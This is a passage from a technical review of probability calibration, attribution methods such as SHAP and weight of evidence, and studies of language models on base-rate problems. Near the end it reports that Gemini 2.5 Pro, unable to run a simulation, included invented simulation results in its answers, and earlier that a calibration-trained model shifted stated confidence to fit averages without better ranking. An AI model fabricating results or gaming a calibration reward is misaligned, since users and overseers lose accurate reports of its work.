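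Hu adds a dilemma. To know that a calibrated score means the same thing for two people, one must know that the tested groups include the right reference class for each of them. But anyone who could find that class could look up its rate directly and would not need the assurance. Saying that scores mean the same thing on average does not help much either. Emily learns little about her own score from hearing that white people as a whole receive accurate ones.

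Roth and Tolbert give the best reply. They accept that data cannot settle the probability for a single person, but argue that when a model makes thousands of predictions, reconciliation keeps an institution from being stuck with two equally well-supported models that often disagree. In Hu's example, a rival model that used sex would give women 67.5% and men 92.5%. Checking outcomes for either sex would show that the original score was wrong for that group, and Emily's corrected figure would be within three points of the rate for white women aged 20. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases are enough to bring two fairly accurate models within five points of each other for 95% of people.

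That answers the worry that an institution's scores are arbitrary. It doesn't refute Hu's narrower claim, because the procedure doesn't establish that race, age and sex are the only facts that matter to Emily. Hu also anticipated an appeal to multicalibration and granted that it improves accuracy. A developer can still name the class and report that, of people with this score and these recorded facts, 70% had the outcome.

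### When the base rate changes

Calibration is also specific to a population. Suppose a hospital uses Forecaster B in a population where 30% of people have the disease instead of 10%. The correction that Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues applied to their antibiotic models, written in terms of odds, multiplies the output odds by the new prior odds divided by the old. Here the factor is 30:70 divided by 10:90, or about 3.9. B's 40% becomes 72% and its 2.5% becomes 9%. Forecaster A's 10% becomes 30%, since A's likelihood ratio is 1 for everyone.

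The correction assumes that the likelihood ratios stay the same, so B would still place 80% of the ill and 13% of the healthy in the high-risk group, and only the mix of ill and healthy people may change. If 300 of 1,000 people in the new place are ill, the high-risk group would contain 240 ill and 93 healthy people. The ill would then make up 72% of the group (240 of 333), as the formula predicts. The assumption may not hold if the two populations differ in how severe the illness is or in what other illnesses people have.

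The correction also fails when the base rate rose because of a fact that the model already uses. Suppose again that B's high-risk group is everyone over 70, and that the new place has the same risks at each age but an older population, with 733 people over 70 in every 1,000. The base rate is again 30%. B's original forecasts are still correct, but the correction would raise the forecast for people over 70 from 40% to 72%, even though only 40% of them are ill.

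Knowing the new base rate is therefore not enough to decide whether to correct the forecasts. One check is to compare the model's average forecast with the new rate. Where only the mix of ill and healthy people has changed, B's uncorrected forecasts average 15%, but the true rate is 30%. In the older population, they average 30% and need no adjustment. *ITU-DESC* reports a related measure, the calibration intercept, which expresses the error in the average forecast on the log-odds scale and is zero when the average is right. Where the correction works, B's intercept would be 1.35, the natural logarithm of the factor of 3.9. But an intercept can be positive for other reasons, such as a changed likelihood ratio, so it can't confirm that the correction's assumption holds.

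### How well calibrated language models are

A language model can output a confidence level for its own answer or a probability for an event. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover both, and results vary widely by model and task.

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports some of the lowest calibration errors for confidence in answers. The median error across tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. Jev, a model designed to return probabilities, had a median of 0.157, and the other 16 language models all had higher medians than Jev. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers with 90–100% confidence, while Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more widely. Models in that test were right far less often than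 90–100% confidence implies.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been at a particular place on a particular day. Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that comes from guessing among four options and stating 25% each time. A human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. The benchmark treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it rewards resolution as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so stating 82.7% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored about 0.143. Its 0.103 means that it could tell its better answers from its worse ones.

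Forecasts of events allow a direct comparison with Forecaster A. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) gave models the notes from a patient's hospital stay so far and asked about later events, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models without web search on questions from a prediction market. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used 300 questions from another market. The constant forecast in the table gives every question the same probability, based on how often the answer was yes.

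| Study | Model | Model's Brier score | Constant forecast's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| Turtel and colleagues | GPT-5 | 0.146 | 0.200 |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 |
| Nel | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.240 |

The open model gpt-oss-120b read pages of clinical notes but scored almost the same as a forecast made without them. It did use the notes, since it gave a patient who went on to have the event a higher forecast than one who did not about 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Like Forecaster C, it had some resolution but lost the benefit through poor calibration. Its calibration error was 0.127, compared with 0.042 for GPT-5. After Turtel and colleagues trained the open model on outcomes, its calibration error fell to 0.040 and its Brier score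 to 0.145. They work for a company that sells such training.

Nel reports a calibration error of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only one of five models to beat the constant forecast. The GPT-5.2 figure is doubtful because the model was probably stating its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, when it had been told to give the probability that the answer was "yes". It gave a number below 50% only once, although 60% of the questions resolved "no" and 65% of its yes-or-no answers were correct.

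Training a model to be calibrated can make it more like Forecaster A. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that penalised the squared gap between its confidence and its correctness. Calibration error fell, but the model became no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It had learned to shift its confidence among a few high values until the average was about right. On a hard mathematics test, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its confidence was only 9.7% lower. First fine-tuning the model on examples with a wide spread of confidence values improved both its calibration and how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones.

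*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found the opposite pattern: the model's forecasts were informative about which problems it was more likely to solve, but far too high on average. Its stated chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis averaged 62%, but it resolved nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.093. Yet when a solved conjecture was compared with an unsolved one, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time.

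Most of that error behaves like a wrong base rate. If we calculate from the average forecast in each band, dividing all the model's odds by about 16 would lower its mean forecast to 10% and its Brier score to roughly 0.087, slightly better than the constant forecast. With only nine successes, the improvement could easily be luck. The factor of 16 also comes from these outcomes, so applying it to new conjectures means assuming they are about as hard for the model as these were.

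## Mathematical analysis of attribution methods

Attribution methods try to measure how much each input feature contributed to a single output, which a record of forecasts and outcomes cannot show. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the most widely used of these methods. SHAP starts from a base value and adds one contribution per feature to reach the output. This sum looks like a base rate plus case-specific evidence, and a developer could easily present it that way.

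### How SHAP divides an output

SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is the profit they add, averaged over the groups they might join. In SHAP the features are the employees and the model's output is the profit:

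1. Choose a set of background cases and average the model's output over them. This is the base value.
2. Put the features in some order. Give every background case the patient's own value for the first feature, average the output again, and record the change.
3. Do the same with the next feature, keeping the values already replaced, until every feature has the patient's value.
4. Repeat this for every possible order and average the changes recorded for each feature.

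As a formula, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the average output when only the features in S have the patient's values. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In any one order, the changes add up to the output minus the base value, so their averages do too.

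Take a model that calculates the log odds of a disease (in natural logarithms) as

−4 + 0.05 × age + 2 × test

where the test counts as 1 if positive and 0 if negative. A patient aged 70 with a positive test gets −4 + 3.5 + 2 = 1.5, a probability of 82%. For a linear formula like this one, the order makes no difference, and each contribution is the coefficient times the gap between the patient's value and the background average. The table explains the same output with two sets of background cases.

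| | Mean age 40, 10% positive | Mean age 70, 50% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1.8 | 0.5 |
| Age | +1.5 | 0 |
| Test | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Output | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the older background, age contributes nothing because this patient is exactly as old as the average background case. A user who sees only "age: 0" could wrongly conclude that the model ignores age. Both columns are correct, and choosing between them is the reference class problem again.

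### Why the base value is not the base rate

Suppose the younger background consists of 3,000 patients, 2,000 aged 25 and 1,000 aged 70. Their mean age is 40. The test is positive for 300 of them (10%), most of whom are older patients.

| Patients | Number | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, negative test | 1,950 | −2.75 | 6% |
| Aged 25, positive test | 50 | −0.75 | 32% |
| Aged 70, negative test | 750 | −0.5 | 38% |
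| Aged 70, positive test | 250 | 1.5 | 82% |

The log odds average −1.8, which is SHAP's base value and converts to a probability of 14%, but the probabilities themselves average 21%. The two figures differ because the log-odds scale stretches probabilities near 0% and 100%. If the model is calibrated, 21% of these patients are ill, and the log odds of that base rate are −1.34. Reporting the base value as the base rate would understate how common the disease is by a third. It would also overstate the evidence, because the patient's findings would appear to multiply the odds by 27 when they actually multiply them by 17.

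A developer can avoid the wrong base rate by applying SHAP to probabilities instead of log odds. If we replace each feature's value without regard to the other, the base value is 21%, age adds 27 percentage points and the test adds 34, for a total of 82%. The contributions are then differences in probability, which Good rejected as a measure of support. Standard SHAP can therefore start from the base rate or measure contributions in log odds, but generally not both.

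### Filling in the facts that are missing

Calculating v(S) requires choosing values for the features outside S. One option is to draw them from the background cases without regard to what is known about the patient. I will call this independent filling, because it treats the known and unknown features as statistically independent.

The alternative, conditional filling, draws the missing values only from background cases that match the patient on the known facts. If a patient is known to be 70, independent filling gives a 10% chance of a positive test, the rate among all 3,000 patients, while conditional filling gives 25%, the rate among patients aged 70.

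The choice of filling method changes the explanation even for the simple linear model. With independent filling, age contributes 1.5 and the test 1.8. With conditional filling, age contributes 1.09 and the test 2.21, because a positive test makes it more likely that the patient is old, so part of the effect of age is attributed to the test. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, that the two methods agree only if the features are independent.

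Conditional filling can give credit to a fact that the model never uses. If we delete age from the formula and keep the test, age still gets a contribution of 0.15, because knowing that the patient is 70 makes a positive test more likely. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a model that predicts diabetes progression. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional filling gave them non-zero contributions. An auditor checking whether a loan model uses a forbidden characteristic could wrongly conclude that it does.

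Conditional filling also needs a lot of data. If every value in a patient's record is unique, matching on any one value leaves only that patient. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature then gets equal credit. In practice, software has to estimate the distribution of the missing values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this with models pretrained on many tables of data.

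Independent filling avoids these problems, but it can query the model about impossible people, such as pregnant men. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another option, which fills in the missing facts according to what would follow if someone intervened to set the known facts, but this requires knowing what causes what.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of contributions adds up to the output and satisfies two other reasonable conditions, given a choice of how to fill in missing features. They defined SHAP by filling in missing features based on the known ones, but then offered approximations that assume features are independent. Two programs can therefore produce different "SHAP values" for the same prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the existence of so many versions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

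Conditional filling is better for separating the base rate from the evidence, because learning someone's age changes how likely a positive test is. Independent filling is better for finding out which inputs the model uses.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, a method for models with smooth outputs such as neural networks, compares the patient with one chosen baseline case. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the patient x and adds up how steeply the output changes with each feature along the way:

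IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. The contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs.

Programmers often set every feature of the baseline to zero. For the example patient, this gives a starting value of −4, with 3.5 for age and 2 for the test. These add up to the model's output, but they compare the patient with a newborn who tested negative, whose 2% risk is not a base rate for any group. The choice of what zero represents can also be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that includes gender and use Shapley values with an all-zeros baseline to explain its output for one man. If men are coded as 0, being male contributes nothing, but if they are coded as 1, it contributes −10, although the two models are equivalent. Using the average as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but it compares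 the man with someone who is half male and half female.

Baselines matter more when features interact. Suppose two drugs cause harm only in combination, and a patient takes both. Sarpong and Commey work through the equivalent formula, f = x₁ × x₂. Each drug gets half the credit if the baseline is someone who takes neither, but the second drug gets all of it if the baseline is someone who already takes the first. Several sets of conditions single out integrated gradients as the only acceptable method, but Sarpong and Commey note that each set fixes the kind of path in advance.

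### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions can be no better than guessing for some questions about a model. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to features add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's own function.

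The user in the theorem sees a feature's contribution and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the patient, for instance that risk rises with age or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates of correct answers when each description is true, taken for the worst model that fits it. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a coin flip does equally well.

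A model whose only feature is age shows why. If a 70-year-old patient's risk is 10 percentage points above the average, a complete method has to give age a contribution of +10 points. The contribution compares the patient with the whole background, so it is the same whether risk rises or falls with age around 70. The general proof keeps the model fixed near the patient and changes it elsewhere to give the contribution any chosen value.

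Two assumptions make this possible. The first is that the feature varies continuously around the patient's value and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with many distinct values, but that does not cover a yes-or-no test result, which has only two. The second is that the class of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this assumption, but linear models do not, and all the common methods correctly recover a linear model's behaviour.

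A worst-case theorem leaves open whether attributions work for typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could reveal if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. The accuracy of integrated gradients also depended on the baseline, and the method provides no way to tell in advance which baseline to use.

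The theorem is less of a problem for a split with only two parts, because the total contribution of all the features is still, by definition, the output minus the average output. But a user cannot safely read a single feature's contribution as a prediction of what would happen if that fact changed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to ten features, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

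Another theorem concerns rankings of features by importance across many cases. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows the features' importance in each model, and a stable one stays the same when the developer retrains the model. "Complete" has a different meaning here, which is that the ranking must place one feature above the other in every pair.

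The proof takes a few lines and has been checked by computer. It assumes that for any two correlated features, some training runs produce a model that relies more on the first and others produce a model that relies more on the second. A complete ranking that stays the same across these models must therefore be unfaithful to at least one of them. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They propose averaging the importance scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties. A lender could also treat income and the ratio of debt to income as one group, so it would not need to rank them against each other.

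### Weight of evidence as an explanation

Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, made an early version of the proposal to show the base rate separately from the evidence. The 2021 method of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues develops it in more detail. It applies the log-odds form of Bayes' rule to a hypothesis h and an alternative h′, which can be "no disease" or a rival diagnosis, given evidence e:

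log [P(h | e) / P(h′ | e)] = log [P(h) / P(h′)] + log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

Unlike SHAP's base value, the first term on the right is the log odds of the base rate itself. To divide the evidence among features, the method takes them in order and conditions each on those before it:

weight of feature i = log [P(eᵢ | e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, h) / P(eᵢ | e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, h′)]

A model that chooses among many diagnoses needs several comparisons, which the algorithm makes in steps:

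1. Start with all the possible diagnoses.
2. Keep a subset that includes the predicted diagnosis and set the others aside. The subset can be a natural group, such as viral diseases, or one that the evidence strongly favours and that contains roughly half of the remaining diagnoses.
3. Calculate the prior log odds of the diagnoses kept against those set aside.
4. Calculate the weight of each feature, or group of related features, and add the weights together.
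5. Show the user the prior, the weights and their total. Repeat from step 2 until only the predicted diagnosis remains.

An explanation of a flu diagnosis might first compare viral with bacterial diseases and then flu with other viral diseases. Each comparison has its own base rate, so a disclosure that followed this structure would contain several base rates.

Most classifiers calculate the probability of a diagnosis given the findings, but the formula needs the probability of the findings given a diagnosis. For such black-box models, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a second model that estimates how common the findings are among cases with each predicted diagnosis. They use the original model's predictions rather than the patients' true diagnoses because they want to explain the model. The second model needs fitting only once. If there are too many features to estimate jointly, it can treat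 them as independent given the diagnosis, though this makes it somewhat less accurate.

This step can give wrong results if the predictions are labels instead of probabilities. Suppose the example model labels a patient ill when the probability exceeds 50%. Only the 250 older patients with a positive test get that label, so the base rate appears to be 8% when it should be 21%. The weight of evidence for those patients becomes infinite, because nobody with the same findings gets the other label. An approximate second model would probably produce a finite number, which would hide the problem. Counting each background patient as partly ill and partly healthy, in proportion to the model's probability, gives the right base rate and the right total.

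The order of the features also matters, as it did for the clinic patient in the first worked example. For the patient aged 70 with a positive test, the prior is −1.34 and the total weight of evidence is 2.84, however we divide it:

| Order | Weight of age | Weight of test |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| Test first | 0.48 | 2.36 |

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest choosing an order that reflects known independence between features, sorting the features by weight, or picking an order at random. One can also average over all the orders, as SHAP does, which gives 0.89 for age and 1.96 for the test. This is SHAP with conditional filling, except that it averages the probabilities before converting them to log odds. It starts from the true base rate and uses the right units, but it needs good estimates of how the features occur together.

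### How well the method performed

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues first tested whether their method could recover known weights. They used a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that features are independent given the diagnosis and calculates the weights internally. They hid those weights, estimated them from the classifier's predictions, and compared the estimates with the true values. The estimates improved with more data and worsened gradually as the number of features grew. The test was easy because the model used to estimate the weights made the same independence assumption as the classifier, an advantage that would be absent with a neural network.

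They then compared the stability of weight of evidence with that of SHAP and LIME, which explains an output by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs for similar cases. To measure stability, they searched for the small change to a case that altered its explanation the most. Explanations that change wildly are hard to trust, but those that barely change may miss real differences. On all but one of the datasets, weight of evidence was on average at least as close to the desired level of stability as SHAP and LIME. This is useful, but a stable explanation can still be wrong, and they did not measure which method gave the most accurate split.

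### Checking attribution scores with weight of evidence

*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a different purpose. It tests a hypothesis about an explanation, such as that sex and ticket class are the features that matter for predicting whether a passenger survived the Titanic. The method runs LIME or SHAP repeatedly on one passenger and counts how often it picks those two features. If 45 of 50 runs do so, the final odds are 9 to 1. The hypothesis has a prior probability of one in four, or odds of 1 to 3, so the weight of evidence is log 27, about 3.3. That prior is about which features matter and does not depend on how many passengers survived.

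LIME gave a positive weight for all 50 passengers, and an infinite one for 27 of them because every run picked sex and class. SHAP gave an infinite positive weight for 23 passengers and an infinite negative weight for the other 27. Its results hardly vary between runs, so for a given passenger it picks those two features either every time or never. An infinite weight therefore shows only that the runs agree, and a method that made the same mistake in every run would also get one.

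The calculation is also inconsistent, because the prior covers every set of features that includes the two named ones, but a run counts in favour only if it selects exactly those two. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that requiring an exact match may be too strict.

Their experiment with artificial data is more informative, because they knew which three of the ten features determined the outcome. The other seven were mixtures of those three with added noise. When there was little noise, the model used the mixtures, so LIME's choices matched the features the model relied on much better than they matched the three true ones. An accurate explanation of a model can therefore be a poor guide to what determines the outcome, and the split a model computes can differ from the true statistical split.

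### Which models have an exact split

A naive Bayes classifier's prediction splits exactly into a base rate and a weight for each feature, and the weights can be added in any order. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave an example in 2019 in which the model predicted that a breast tumour was cancerous. The base rate and the tumour's radius and area all counted slightly against cancer, but the concavity and compactness of its cells counted strongly in favour. The split describes the model exactly, but it describes patients correctly only if the features are independent given the diagnosis.

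For logistic regression, the type of model in the worked example, the total weight of evidence is exactly the output minus the prior log odds, once someone supplies a base rate. The individual weights need a further assumption. The −4 is the log odds for a newborn with a negative test, not the prior. The 2 compares a positive test with a negative one, whereas the weight of evidence compares knowing that the test is positive with not knowing the result.

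The antibiotic web application also uses this subtraction, which works for any model that outputs a probability, including a neural network. If nobody has disclosed a base rate, a developer can average the model's probabilities over a stated population and convert the average to log odds.

| Model | Total weight of evidence | Weight of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Exact | Exact in any order |
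| Models that store how features occur together in each class | Exact | Exact for a stated order |
| Logistic regression | Exact for a stated base rate | Requires assumptions about how features are related |
| Other models that output probabilities | Exact for a stated population | Requires an estimate of how features occur together |
| Models that output only a label | Not available from one output | Not available from one output |

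Separating the base rate from the case-specific evidence is therefore easier than dividing that evidence among features. But the subtraction describes only the model's outputs, and a neural network may never calculate the two parts separately.

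## Tests of language models on base-rate problems

Experimenters can test whether a language model combines a base rate with evidence by giving it problems whose correct answers they can calculate. In the easiest problems, the prompt includes every number needed for the calculation. Models do much worse when they have to supply some of the numbers themselves.

### GPT-4 and the screening test

In an early test on medical cases, published in NEJM AI as *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) checked GPT-4 for ten biases known from research on human judgment. The model answered as 500 imaginary clinicians with different specialties and levels of experience, each of whom read two versions of ten short cases (Petrova, 2025, *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*).

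One case described a positive viral screening test, with high disease prevalence in one version and low prevalence in the other. GPT-4 corrected for false positives 94% of the time in one version and 93% in the other, so it showed essentially no base-rate neglect. It did badly on the other nine biases. For example, it recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave survival rates and 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates, a gap of 63 percentage points. Earlier research on physicians found a gap of 34 points.

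The order of the facts also affected GPT-4's answers. It always listed pulmonary embolism as a possible diagnosis when the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when the case opened with a history of chronic lung disease. A model can therefore handle a stated prevalence correctly and still weigh the same evidence differently depending on where it appears. The pattern did not carry over to Gemini 1.0 Pro, which showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and both models are now long out of date.

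In another early study, GPT-4 also estimated the starting probability. AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT outperforms clinicians in post-negative test disease probability* reports that GPT-4 did better than clinicians when a chest X-ray or mammogram was negative, but not as well when the result was positive. When a disease is rare, its probability is harder to estimate after a positive result, because after a negative one almost any sensible method gives a probability near zero.

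### Two modes in the same models

In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) tested models with prompts that gave fewer of the numbers at each stage. When the prompt gave all the numbers, the best of the 15 models did better than people. The next test gave the base rate but left the model to judge the strength of the evidence. The prompt described a sample of 100 professors, either 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities or the reverse. It then described one of them, Jason, and asked for the probability that he was a computer scientist.

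The test can be scored even though nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for such a description. The prior odds are 3 in one version and 1/3 in the other. If the description multiplies the odds by D, the final odds are 3D and D/3, so the correct ratio between them is 9 for any D. A model that ignores the base rate gives the same odds in both versions, a ratio of 1. The human results in the table come from earlier experiments with a 70 to 30 split, for which the correct ratio is about 5.4.

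| | Uninformative description | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ratio for models | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| People (correct ratio 5.4) | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When Jason sounded like a computer scientist, GPT-4o gave him a 78% chance of being one in the first sample and 74% in the second. On the log-odds scale, the base rate had about 10% of its proper influence, compared with about 40% for people. GPT-4o's ratio for the uninformative description was perfect, but it could get that ratio just by repeating the 75% or 25% from the prompt.

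Li and Rui call these two modes normative and representative. In the normative mode, the model follows Bayes' rule, and in the representative mode it judges by how closely the description resembles a typical member of the group. Small changes in wording could switch the models between modes. Replacing "indicate" with "compute", or "probability" with "posterior probability", made the models work through Bayes' rule step by step.

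The last test gave no numbers. It described Adam, who resembled a student of agricultural or veterinary science, and asked how likely he was to be a graduate student in that field, in business or in computer science. The models estimated that the other two fields were at least four times as common, but their probabilities for Adam still rose with his similarity to students in each field (correlations of 0.87 to 0.98) and fell as the field became more common. With only one description and three fields, such correlations can easily arise, so their exact values mean little.

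Rewording the prompt was less effective here. Li and Rui wrote four prompts that put increasing emphasis on Bayes' rule, and only the last made GPT-4o calculate step by step. Even then, it used the wrong base rate. When asked separately, it estimated that 2% to 4% of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science, but in the calculation it used figures between 10% and 30%. Starting from 20% instead of 3% multiplies the prior odds by eight, an error as large as adding a fairly strong piece of invented evidence.

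Li and Rui suspect that training on human preferences causes the similarity mode and that practice on worked mathematics problems causes the normative mode. Preference training rewards a model for whatever distinguishes a preferred answer from a rejected one, without accounting for how common each kind of case is. Their experiments did not test this explanation.

### A prior, likelihoods and a posterior in one conversation

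Psychologists at Harvard asked models for all the parts of Bayes' rule, so that they could check whether the parts fitted together. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem that Cao and colleagues had given to people in 2019. Each model went through it in 420 separate conversations, which had three parts:

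1. The prompt introduced two hospital colleagues, a man and a woman, and explained that one was a doctor and one a nurse, without saying which. The model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor (the prior).
2. The model learned that the man, or in other conversations the woman, had recently performed surgery, and estimated the chance again (the posterior).
3. The model estimated what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses of that person's sex perform surgery (the likelihoods).

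In half of the conversations, the third part came first.

The median prior that the man was the doctor was 67% for Claude and 73% for GPT-4o. If 20% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, the likelihood ratio is 20. With GPT-4o's prior, a man who has performed surgery is then 98% likely to be the doctor and a woman who has done so is 88% likely, a ten-point gap that comes entirely from the prior.

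In 99% to 100% of trials, though, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the posterior 100% for either sex, whatever the prior. People's estimates of that share were above 0%.

Vitali and Banaji conclude that both models can apply Bayes' rule well enough for practical purposes, although their reasoning is more rigid than people's. The evidence that the models used the base rate is weak, because a model that ignored its own prior would also have been right to answer 100%.

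The order of the questions had a large effect. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when the likelihoods came first, but its median posterior was 95% when they came last. Going from a prior of 67% to a posterior of 95% takes a likelihood ratio of about 9, yet Claude then gave likelihoods that implied an infinite ratio. A developer who displayed the prior, likelihood ratio and posterior together would be showing inconsistent numbers. Asking for the likelihoods first would remove the inconsistency but would not show whether the prior had affected the posterior. GPT-4o showed a similar order effect, and people showed a smaller one.

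### How models judged someone else's use of base rates

Vitali and Banaji also had the models judge other people's use of base rates. The models first solved a problem of their own about a pilot and a flight attendant, then answered some unrelated questions. They were then given a scenario in which a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and Person X says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. The models rated that statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence.

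People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2, and Claude's were 1. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justness every time. In another experiment, the models had imaginary money to share with Person X. Claude typically gave nothing to a Person X who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor, and 15 cents to one who thought the two were equally likely. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents to both.

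Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the term fits people better than it fits the models. If nurses never perform surgery, as the models answered, then the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. People who think some nurses operate cannot give this reason for condemning Person X. The reason is also weaker for similar statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. The models condemned Person X for all three, while people were milder and did not significantly condemn the statement about construction workers.

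A model that treats any use of group statistics as prejudice might omit a base rate from its explanation even when the rate influenced its answer, but these experiments did not test that.

### Models from 2026

Newer models can solve base-rate problems almost perfectly when the prompt states all the numbers. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) used 2,976 problems about a hidden fact that is either true or false. Each prompt stated a prior of 25%, 50% or 75% and gave six reports, three from each of two sources. Every report was 65% likely to be correct, and the prompt explained how much reports from the same source shared their errors.

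Claude Opus 5.5 came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact answer in all but two problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol in all but one. The priors and the evidence varied so much that neither model could have done this by ignoring one or the other.

Two cheaper models made opposite mistakes. GPT-6 Luna gave too little weight to the evidence. It repeated the stated prior in about 53% of its answers, and on average its log odds moved only about 28% as far as they should have. This is the reverse of base-rate neglect, so a warning that AI systems neglect base rates would be the wrong advice for Luna's users. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to reports that agreed with each other.

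Opus and Sol used their reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering, while Haiku and Luna had theirs turned off. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared the two settings within the same models. They invented eight classes of protein, stated a prior for each, and gave the exact probabilities of various measurements. Without reasoning, the final answers put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the correct class than an exact calculation did. With reasoning, three open models came close to the exact probabilities.

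A harder version required simulation because it had no solution that the model could write out. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run a simulation, and its answers included invented simulation results. Once it could run Python code, its answers closely matched the reference calculation.

Both studies also found limits. Shao and colleagues reran 998 of their problems, using words instead of numbers to describe how far the reports shared errors. The problems still stated the prior and each report's accuracy. Opus and Sol had both matched the exact answer in all 998 original versions, but in the reworded versions Opus matched it in 319 and Sol in 435. Part of the drop is unavoidable, since the exact answer depends on the removed numbers.

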